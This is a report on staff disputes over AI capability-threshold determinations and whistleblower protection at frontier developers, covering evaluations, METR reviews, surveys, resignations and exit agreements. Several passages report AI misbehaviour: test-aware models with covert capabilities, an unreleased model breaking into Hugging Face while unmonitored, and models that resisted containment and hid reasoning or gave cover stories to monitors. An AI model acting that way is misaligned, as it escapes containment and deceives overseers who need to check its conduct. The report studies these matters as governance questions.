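# Employee dissent over AI capability thresholds and whistleblower protection at frontier developers

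## How developers decide that a model has crossed a threshold, and where staff can disagree

A small number of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of such models, defines a *frontier developer* as a company that has trained, or begun training, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Many of these companies publish a *safety framework*, which sets out their own rules for assessing and managing catastrophic risks from their models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The company writes the rules, runs the tests and decides what the results mean, and employees sometimes disagree with its decision. Companies have internal channels for reporting rule-breaking, and some laws protect employees who report violations or dangers, but it is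 much less clear whether either covers disputes about technical judgment.

Safety frameworks are built around *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards or further analysis. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each field of risk, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing the model. At Critical, it also needs them during development.

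The consequences of crossing a threshold differ between companies and have changed over time. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026 the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and it does not commit to meeting those recommendations on its own. Anthropic also uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents, so a threshold in the policy need not match anything in the statute.

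A *threshold determination* is the developer's decision, based on inference from tests, about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Developers cannot test directly whether the model would enable a novice to build a weapon, so evaluators use proxies such as written questions, the planning of harmless laboratory work, and attacks on simulated computer networks. They infer an ability from the proxy score, then infer what someone with the model could do outside the test.

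Test results depend heavily on *elicitation*, the testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. A model may refuse a question that a determined attacker could get it to answer, or fail a task on one attempt and succeed on the tenth. OpenAI's evaluators are supposed to use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps). Even so, OpenAI regards a single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that a model has crossed a threshold than a low score is that it has not. Models that can recognise a test are a further difficulty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common, and models' covert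 capabilities stronger, than the company believes.

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. But its decision on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence about how sound the tests were.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires the most judgment. The company considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The second case requires that Anthropic observe or expect twice the rate of progress it would see without significant AI contributions to research, that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling, and that a continuation of the trend seem likely to bring still more acceleration. Doubling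 here means two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows 9-fold, and a doubled year would bring 81-fold growth. The doubling is hard to establish because nobody can observe how fast the company would have moved without its models. In July 2026 Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

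Outside experts with access to the company's data have already read this threshold differently. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, saw a private version of Anthropic's August report and extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this with the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing. In the card, Anthropic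 judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research, but an employee who wanted to dispute Anthropic's determination would first have to specify which of the two they meant.

### The decision procedure in Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. Under it the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and discusses there whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. It also analyses individual models between reports, for example when it releases one significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. A Risk Report passes through the following steps:

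1. Anthropic's subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. The company asks for comprehensive internal feedback, with a focus on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. It usually consults trusted outsiders too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff responsible for implementing the policy, receive the report together with the feedback. These two people make the final determination on whether the risk assessment is adequate, and on any plans for development or deployment that follow from it.
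4. After approval they promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the Board of Directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that selects some of the directors.

This order has one exception. The Board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that the company's models add little to the dangers that other developers' models already pose.

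An employee who disagrees has an opening at the second step, and a real one, because the objection goes up with the report to the chief executive and afterwards to the Board and the Trust. The policy does not, however, give staff a vote or require anyone to answer an objection. In the ordinary case the Board and the Trust hear of the disagreement only after the decision. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes the "judgment calls" on what the policy means, so a quarrel about the wording of a threshold ends up with one of the two people who applied it. (Reports that the company has broken its own policy go through a separate channel.)

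The determination can also affect who else checks it. Anthropic must obtain an external review when the public version of a Risk Report has significant redactions and the report covers a model that the company has concluded crosses the automated-research threshold. If the company concludes that the model has not crossed the threshold, this requirement does not apply, although the Trust can still request a review. Staff see more of the report than the public does, since at least 200 employees receive the final version without redactions and all staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted one.

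At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the test results and can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. Employees may request a summary of the results and of the group's recommendation on capability levels. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had begun to rewrite its Preparedness Framework after finding that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattack capability. OpenAI nonetheless applied the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that more evidence and tests had led it to believe Astra did meet that threshold. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier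 Safety Framework, internal councils such as the AGI Safety Council were to approve the company's response once a model reached an early-warning level.

### Five kinds of disagreement

An employee who thinks that a determination is wrong, or that the company has handled it badly, may believe that:

- (a) the tests under-elicited the model;
- (b) management misread the wording of the threshold;
- (c) the company skipped a test or a step that it had promised;
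- (d) the published account leaves out contrary evidence; or
- (e) the safeguards are too weak for the capability that the tests found.

These objections call for different kinds of proof. A skipped step is the easiest to prove because it shows up in the company's records. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses, which are listed on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy mentioned, a sixfold buffer in scale between the tested model and the danger level. Anyone with the dates and the test plans could have confirmed both lapses without judging how dangerous the model was.

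According to the same review, some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers take the best of several attempts, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which they ask the model to reason in steps before it answers. The company thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. The missing techniques were on record, but their effect on the scores was not, so an employee who thought the effect was large would have needed new tests to show it. A serious lapse can therefore be harder to prove than a minor one. By Anthropic's account, the three-day delay even improved the evaluations because the teams used it to refine their elicitation, whereas a badly elicited test delivered on time could do far more harm without breaking any rule.

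Anthropic's threshold for automated research is complex enough that, before each of two clarifications in 2026, two careful readers could have agreed on every measurement and still disagreed about whether a model had crossed it. In April Anthropic acknowledged that its February text, which referred to compressing two years of progress into one, could mean either doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. It had meant the former. In July it clarified that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress stays constant or slows, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

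Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) found a small but clear defect in the report's summary of an internal survey of the model's users, which counted one missing response as a negative response. METR also objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own evaluations. A published account can therefore be inadequate even when the determination it defends is correct, so an employee who reports the inadequacy need not show that the model is dangerous.

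Staff who object to safeguards accept the capability finding but question whether the protection is sufficient. In practice, this objection can be hard to separate from a dispute about capability. When an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in 2026, the relevant monitoring was not running on it. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The gap in safeguards therefore resulted from a mistake about capability.

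### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer wants to know whether its new model gives novices dangerous help in biology. As a proxy, it asks 40 people with basic scientific training to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that requires similar skills. Twenty of them have the model and twenty have only the internet. The model group scores 50% on average and the internet group 30%, with a standard deviation of 20 points in each group. The company's safety framework sets the threshold at a ratio of 2.0 between the two mean scores. Management concludes that the model has not crossed the threshold, but an evaluator on the testing team disagrees.

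The ratio is 50 / 30 = 1.67. With so few participants it is uncertain, and a standard approximation shows by how much:

- The standard error of each mean is 20 / √20 = 4.47 points.
- As a share of the mean, that is 4.47 / 50 = 0.089 with the model and 4.47 / 30 = 0.149 without it.
- The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is √(0.089² + 0.149²) = 0.174.
- The logarithm of 1.67 is 0.511. For groups of this size a 95% interval extends 2.02 standard errors either way, from 0.159 to 0.863.
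- Converted back into ratios, the interval runs from about 1.2 to 2.4.

The model almost certainly helps, since the whole interval lies above 1.0. Management can say that the best estimate is well short of the 2.0 threshold. The evaluator can reply that the trial has not ruled out a doubling, since someone who started with no view about the ratio would still see a roughly 15% chance that the true value is above 2.0. Both are right about the numbers, but they disagree about who bears the burden of proof, and the data cannot settle that. A larger trial might help, but if the ratio and the spread stayed the same, the company would need about 70 people in each group before the upper end of the interval fell below 2.0.

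The question of who bears the burden of proof also arises in real frameworks. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, which would favour the evaluator. Version 3.4 calls for a discussion of whether the company believes it has crossed one. The invented threshold of 2.0 is also more precise than its real counterparts, because "significantly help" and "meaningful counterfactual assistance" have no number.

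The evaluator's objection could take any of the five forms.

| Kind of disagreement | The evaluator's objection in the invented case |
|---|---|
| (a) Weak elicitation | The trial used a version of the model that refused some questions, and without the refusals the first group would have scored at least 60%, which puts the ratio at 2.0 or more. |
| (b) Misread wording | The framework requires the company to rule out a doubling, so management should have compared 2.4 with the line and not 1.67. |
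| (c) Skipped step | The framework promises a second trial with new participants before any determination, and the company never ran it. |
| (d) Omitted evidence | The published report gives the ratio of 1.67 but leaves out the interval and a pilot study that found 2.3. |
| (e) Weak safeguards | Even if 1.67 is below the line, the model's filters are too easy to bypass for a system that raises novices' scores by two thirds. |

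### Whistleblowing and retaliation

An evaluator who loses the argument inside the company may take it elsewhere. *Whistleblowing* is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger by someone inside an organisation to a person or body able to act on it, such as a senior manager, a regulator or the press. *Retaliation* is an employer's punishment of the person who made the report, such as dismissal, demotion or a pay cut. A report is a *protected disclosure* if the law forbids the employer to retaliate for it. The law usually protects only reports of illegality, though under many statutes a reasonable but mistaken belief that someone broke the law is enough. Some statutes also protect reports of serious dangers to health or safety. But safety frameworks originated as companies' own documents, and no general law forbids a manager to read a ratio of 1.67 as "not crossed". Of the five objections, the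 omission of evidence from a published report comes closest to being covered by the usual rule, because misleading investors or customers can itself be illegal. For some employees of frontier developers, SB 53 also protects certain reports of danger and of breaches of its own transparency rules.

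## Recorded disagreements over thresholds and how they became public

Most of the public record of disagreement over threshold determinations concerns Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The record consists mainly of staff surveys that Anthropic published, reviews by METR and a securities filing. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have also voiced fears to the press or when resigning, but these are usually hard to connect to a specific determination.

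### Staff surveys at Anthropic

At the end of 2025, Anthropic's policy included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. As its models improved, Anthropic's automated tests could no longer rule this out. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the threshold, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and the next model, Opus 4.6, scored 0.612. A score above 0.6 did not mean that a model had crossed the threshold, but it required Anthropic to look more closely, which the company did by asking its own staff.

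For Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited 18 members of its technical staff, mainly from the 30 heaviest internal users of its programming tool, Claude Code. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, and Anthropic asked them whether it could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher. Anthropic's rule was to treat the threshold as ruled out if fewer than half said yes and the median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. Nobody thought the model had crossed the threshold, although two participants described it as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats. The median estimate of the productivity boost was twofold.

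Staff disagreed more in the survey on Opus 4.6, reported in the model's February 2026 system card. Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether there was a greater than 50% chance that better scaffolding and tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. This time it deliberately included people who were not heavy users, and it set no numerical rule. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible.

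Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more alarming answers. Several of them had also given answers that conflicted with these, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic said that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, took a more pessimistic view of the model. Its summary of the results gave the count as 0 of 16.

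Five of 16 is 31%. Under the rule for Opus 4.5, the original answers would have ruled out the threshold even without the follow-up, since the median productivity boost was again 100%. But the sample is small. If the 16 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of technical staff who would answer positively would run from 11% to 59%, so a majority would be possible.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, gave more detail about the survey. Anthropic had shown METR the questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. The lowest probability respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so Anthropic would have received a unanimous negative even if every respondent had privately put the chance at 40%. METR rated this a significant issue and recommended adding an option for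 chances below 1%.

METR also thought the framing might have nudged people towards lower estimates, because the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, and it did so in direct messages, where people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer than in a questionnaire. METR had no reason to think this pressure had been strong. One of the five never directly said the chance was below 50%. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR objected to counting the missing response as a negative.

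No respondent is on record as having stood by a positive answer, so the survey is better evidence that the question was ambiguous than that employees firmly dissented. It is also weak evidence of agreement, because Anthropic knew how each respondent had answered. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, pointed to "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure".

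Anthropic called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". On one task, Opus 4.6 sped up low-level code 190-fold with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup represents about 40 hours of expert work, a mark the model passed only with the experimental scaffold.

The company also prepared the risk report that crossing the threshold would have required, so that its compliance would not rest on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". Opus 4.6 already had the security level required by the threshold, so a different determination would have changed little in practice. This lowered the stakes of any staff disagreement with the determination.

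### The dispute over a factor of two

In February 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold from one about a junior researcher's job to one about the pace of AI progress. It clarified the new threshold in version 3.1 of the policy, in April, and again in version 3.4, in July. The April version specified that "progress" meant progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity. This is usually the more demanding reading, because progress also depends on computing power. Before April, an employee who read the threshold as referring to productivity could have been right.

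The change also made it harder for individual researchers to judge whether the threshold had been met. They can tell from their own work whether a model could replace a junior colleague, but judging whether the whole company is moving twice as fast as it otherwise would takes company-wide data and an agreed baseline. Zinner explains that under version 3.4, Anthropic also compares the current pace with the fastest extended progress it has observed without significant AI contributions.

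METR had pointed out in its review of the February report that the two questions can have different answers. Suppose models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of research. Progress could then accelerate greatly even if every surveyed employee truthfully answered that the model could not replace a researcher.

By the summer, the estimates were almost exactly at the threshold. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic reported a significant speedup from AI that fell short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private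 figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The objection was partly about disclosure, since the public text left out a doubt that the company had put in writing. The two sides differed little on the determination itself. METR could find it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold and still agree that catastrophic risk was low, because the threshold is an early warning that fast progress can trigger before the models themselves pose a catastrophic risk. According to Zinner, METR added that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the threshold not having been crossed by then. "Most" leaves room for a minority at Anthropic who leaned the other way or had no view. This is the nearest thing in the record to a split among the company's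 own researchers over the acceleration threshold, and it became public through half a sentence in an outside review.

On the same day, 5 November, METR published a second study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used its researchers' access to company data to estimate how much Anthropic's AI R&D had accelerated. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3, and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The range is too wide to distinguish an estimate of 1.97 from one of 2.

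Even with a precise estimate and agreement on every benchmark score, people could still disagree about what the estimate covers and which baseline to use. Brinsa notes that METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, whereas Anthropic's threshold concerns progress in capabilities overall, including work that is much harder to score. If models were already contributing significantly to research before October 2025, the pace without them was slower than METR's baseline, and the true multiple is higher.

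Some people did reach a firmer conclusion from the published material. A day later, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted version, gave her personal reading in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She concluded that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. This does not contradict her colleagues' tentative view about July, because the newer study described the company in October.

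Anthropic announced its own change of position in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph:

- On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred".
- On 2 November it added that it had already failed to identify one in time in the past. The amended prospectus also warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.
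- On 10 November it announced the determination itself, which it did not base on "what we have observed from current models". It removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The "uncertain" negative for Claude Mythos 5.2 dates from the day before the last version.

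The November determination does not show that the August one was wrong, since the August report covered models up to mid-July and the new determination rests on expectations. But it makes the company's reasoning harder to examine. An outsider with access can recalculate a benchmark trend, whereas a forecast depends on assumptions about models that do not yet exist. In the filing, Anthropic does not identify the future models it has in mind, or say how much acceleration it expects from them and when. Anthropic's redactions also prevented METR from communicating forecasts for future models, among other material. An employee who had seen those forecasts and thought them too high or too low would have to reveal confidential information to argue this publicly.

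### Fears about unreleased models

Press reports of staff unease about testing go back at least to 2024. In July of that year, employees told The Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI denied that it had cut corners. The complaint was fairly definite because a company's records show how long a test lasted, though not whether that was long enough.

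On 24 November 2026, Axios reported wider and less definite fears. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. According to them, many employees no longer believed that Anthropic and OpenAI could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that hid their reasoning or offered a cover story to satisfy human monitors. Several employees also felt that executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were.

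There were more than two dozen sources, so the unease is unlikely to be one person's grievance, but their number does not show how common it is. The sources were anonymous, and some of the people who described the debates worked outside the two companies. "Many employees" is their impression, not a count. People who are alarmed also have more reason to talk to a reporter than satisfied colleagues do. Some support comes from on-the-record statements, such as a September post on X in which Anthropic's alignment lead had written that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe".

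The companies did not deny the problem in the replies that Mills quotes. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security.

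Mills's sources mostly described a dispute over safeguards rather than thresholds. By the time the article appeared, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold for cyberattack capability, and Anthropic had declared its acceleration threshold met. An employee could accept both determinations and still believe that the companies could not control the models well enough to release them. Those who wanted training to stop went further and objected to the companies' whole course, so a corrected test result would hardly have satisfied them.

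Six days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it did so to ensure that safety and security measures kept up with the pace of development. Criticism from the AI safety community was growing at the time. Anthropic had once counted that community as its closest ally, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company's shares rose on the news.

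In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided its next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time, and had delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents" or to a credible concern that one had occurred (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

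The training delay is unlikely to have resulted from staff talking to Axios, because Anthropic's spokesperson had already mentioned a pretraining delay, apparently the same one, in the reply to Mills. The release pause came six days after the article, but that timing is not evidence that the article caused it. Amodei's stated reasons for both steps concern the general standard of safety, not an error in a threshold determination.

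### Resignations in 2026

Two safety-related resignations in the autumn of 2026 drew wide attention, but news outlets did not report a specific threshold determination as a reason for either. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) attributes his decision to concern that AI could cause human extinction. An Associated Press story carried by MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), adds that he was worried about unsafe development practices and about underestimating what AI can do. His reported warning was about AI development in general, whereas an evaluator who complains of weak elicitation is alleging that one set of tests underestimated one model.

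Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) identifies this support as the difference from earlier resignations of this kind. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. A named senior employee is a stronger witness than an anonymous source because readers can judge what he is in a position to know. However, Hubinger confirmed a view of the company's overall preparedness, which no threshold in its policy measures.

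David Robinson's departure from OpenAI was more directly related to release decisions. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moved from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his remark that the company "has thrived by trial and error". OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

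Robinson had worked on many launch reports, so he was unusually well placed to dispute a particular determination. But he blamed the company's culture, not a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). An employer's channel for reporting broken rules is of little use for such a complaint, even when the person making it knows the technical evidence well.

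### Who controlled the technical detail

Nearly all the technical detail about these disagreements reached the public with Anthropic's consent. The company published the split of eleven, three and two in the system card. METR could quote the survey's wording only because Anthropic had shared it. Anthropic also had a general right to veto METR's review, but it did not use the veto or redact anything. It had redaction rights over the November studies as well. In the acceleration assessment, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the material could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removal, so readers know that evidence is missing. For its review of the February report, METR received an internal Anthropic review as non-public evidence, and any objections it contained were not made public.

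Employees who spoke anonymously or resigned did not need the company's approval, but they gave much less detail. One likely reason is that test scores are usually confidential and can identify the person who leaked them, which is not true of general fears. Agreements that restrict what staff may disclose also make them more cautious. Outsiders can learn from these accounts that people inside were worried, but not whether they were right about a particular model.

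The evaluator in the worked example, who saw a 15% chance that the true ratio was above the threshold of 2.0, would face the same obstacles. A reporter might learn that staff had argued about a biology trial. An outside reviewer could publish the full 1.2 to 2.4 interval if the company did not redact it. In a survey with Anthropic's answer options for Opus 4.6, the evaluator would have to choose "unlikely", because 15% is less than 50%, and the company would count that answer as agreement with management.

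## The right to warn: open letters and agreements that kept staff silent

Employees of AI companies normally sign a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to share internal information such as test results. A *non-disparagement* agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even if the criticism is accurate and based on public facts. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to accept a lifelong non-disparagement clause. Those who refused risked losing their *vested equity*, the stake in the company they had already earned.

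### OpenAI's exit agreements

Vox journalist Kelsey Piper saw the agreement and described it on 17 May 2024. According to her report, as quoted in Willison (2024), former employees who declined to sign or later broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach, which helps explain why outsiders had not heard of it. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed.

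Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement. By refusing, he risked equity that he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth. Press estimates of its value ranged from $1.7 million to $2 million. He had no particular disclosure in mind but wanted "to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future". The confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining still applied, so he could give his opinion of OpenAI but could not publish what he had seen there.

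OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the Vox report, according to AIWI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", in a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He added that the company had never taken back anyone's equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo reported that documents leaked to Vox suggested he had known, because he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms.

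On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo could keep his equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also released them from the non-disparagement clause "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual" and promised to remove it from future exit papers.

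It is hard to know how much criticism the clause prevented. Beth Barnes, who signed when she left OpenAI and later founded METR, recalled that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. She found that confidentiality agreements and the informal ways a company can make life harder for its critics were bigger obstacles, and OpenAI's retreat did not change either of them.

### The letter and its four principles

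On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name, and he said he had nothing specific to warn about. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

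The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. **No silencing agreements.** The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. **An anonymous process.** Current and former employees can raise risk-related concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise. The anonymity must be verifiable.
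3. **Open criticism.** Employees may raise such concerns with the same three bodies or with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. **No retaliation for disclosure as a last resort.** The company will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". Once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should try it first. Until then they remain free to go to the public.

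The argument for these principles assumes that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders do not about their models' capabilities, the strength of their safeguards and the level of risk. This assumption is well supported, notably by Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment.

The signatories next argued that companies have financial reasons to avoid oversight and only weak obligations to share what they know, so nobody should rely on them to volunteer it. That argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because SB 53 has since required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, and Anthropic has released survey results that it could have kept private. Companies still choose most of the detail in what they disclose.

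They inferred from this that, without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Outside reviewers such as METR now do some of this, but they depend on what the company shows them. In the worked example, the evaluator knows about a pilot study with a ratio of 2.3, but an outside reviewer who had never heard of the study could not ask for it.

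The letter's fourth premise, that confidentiality agreements prevent employees from voicing concerns to anyone but the company, is too strong as a claim about all concerns. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who criticised the letter, pointed out that staff had long discussed the dangers of AI in public with their leaders' support, as long as they kept confidential information to themselves. But that condition severely limits what staff can say in a dispute about a threshold, because it prevents them from disclosing the test results.

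Finally, the signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were "not yet regulated". This was broadly right about AI risks in 2024, but existing law did offer a way to challenge the contracts. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose Rule 21F-17(a) forbids anyone to impede people from reporting possible securities violations to it. A letter to Altman published by Senator Warren's office (2024) lists their four allegations about OpenAI's agreements:

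- the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC;
- employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities;
- employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, although these contained violations; and
- employees had to waive payments that Congress had intended as an incentive to report.

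OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators, and AIWI found no public record of SEC action. Even a successful complaint would only have removed an obstacle to reporting securities violations, without making a doubtful safety test count as one.

If all five premises hold, they make a good case for giving staff a safe way to report risks to someone competent outside the company. They do not show that staff should ever report those risks to the general public. To justify that, the signatories also had to assume that disclosure by staff would do less harm than silence, and critics focused on this assumption.

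### Objections to disclosure by staff

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes executives' fear of giving staff "carte blanche" to release trade secrets, and The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against whistleblower protection laws on these grounds. The signatories exempted trade secrets in their third principle and accepted in the fourth that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily. But they did not repeat the exemption in the fourth, where the conflict is greatest. How much this matters depends on the threshold. The evaluator could publish a ratio and an interval from the biology trial without revealing how the company trained its model. Evidence about the automation of research is more sensitive because it can help competitors move faster.

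Achiam also warned that disclosing confidential information from AI companies "can be outright dangerous". An account of which laboratory steps a model had helped novices perform could be useful to an attacker. The signatories proposed that employees first send their concerns to a regulator or an independent organisation, so that experts could examine them in private. That is reasonable where such a process exists, but where none does, the fourth principle leaves employees free to publish material that nobody has checked.

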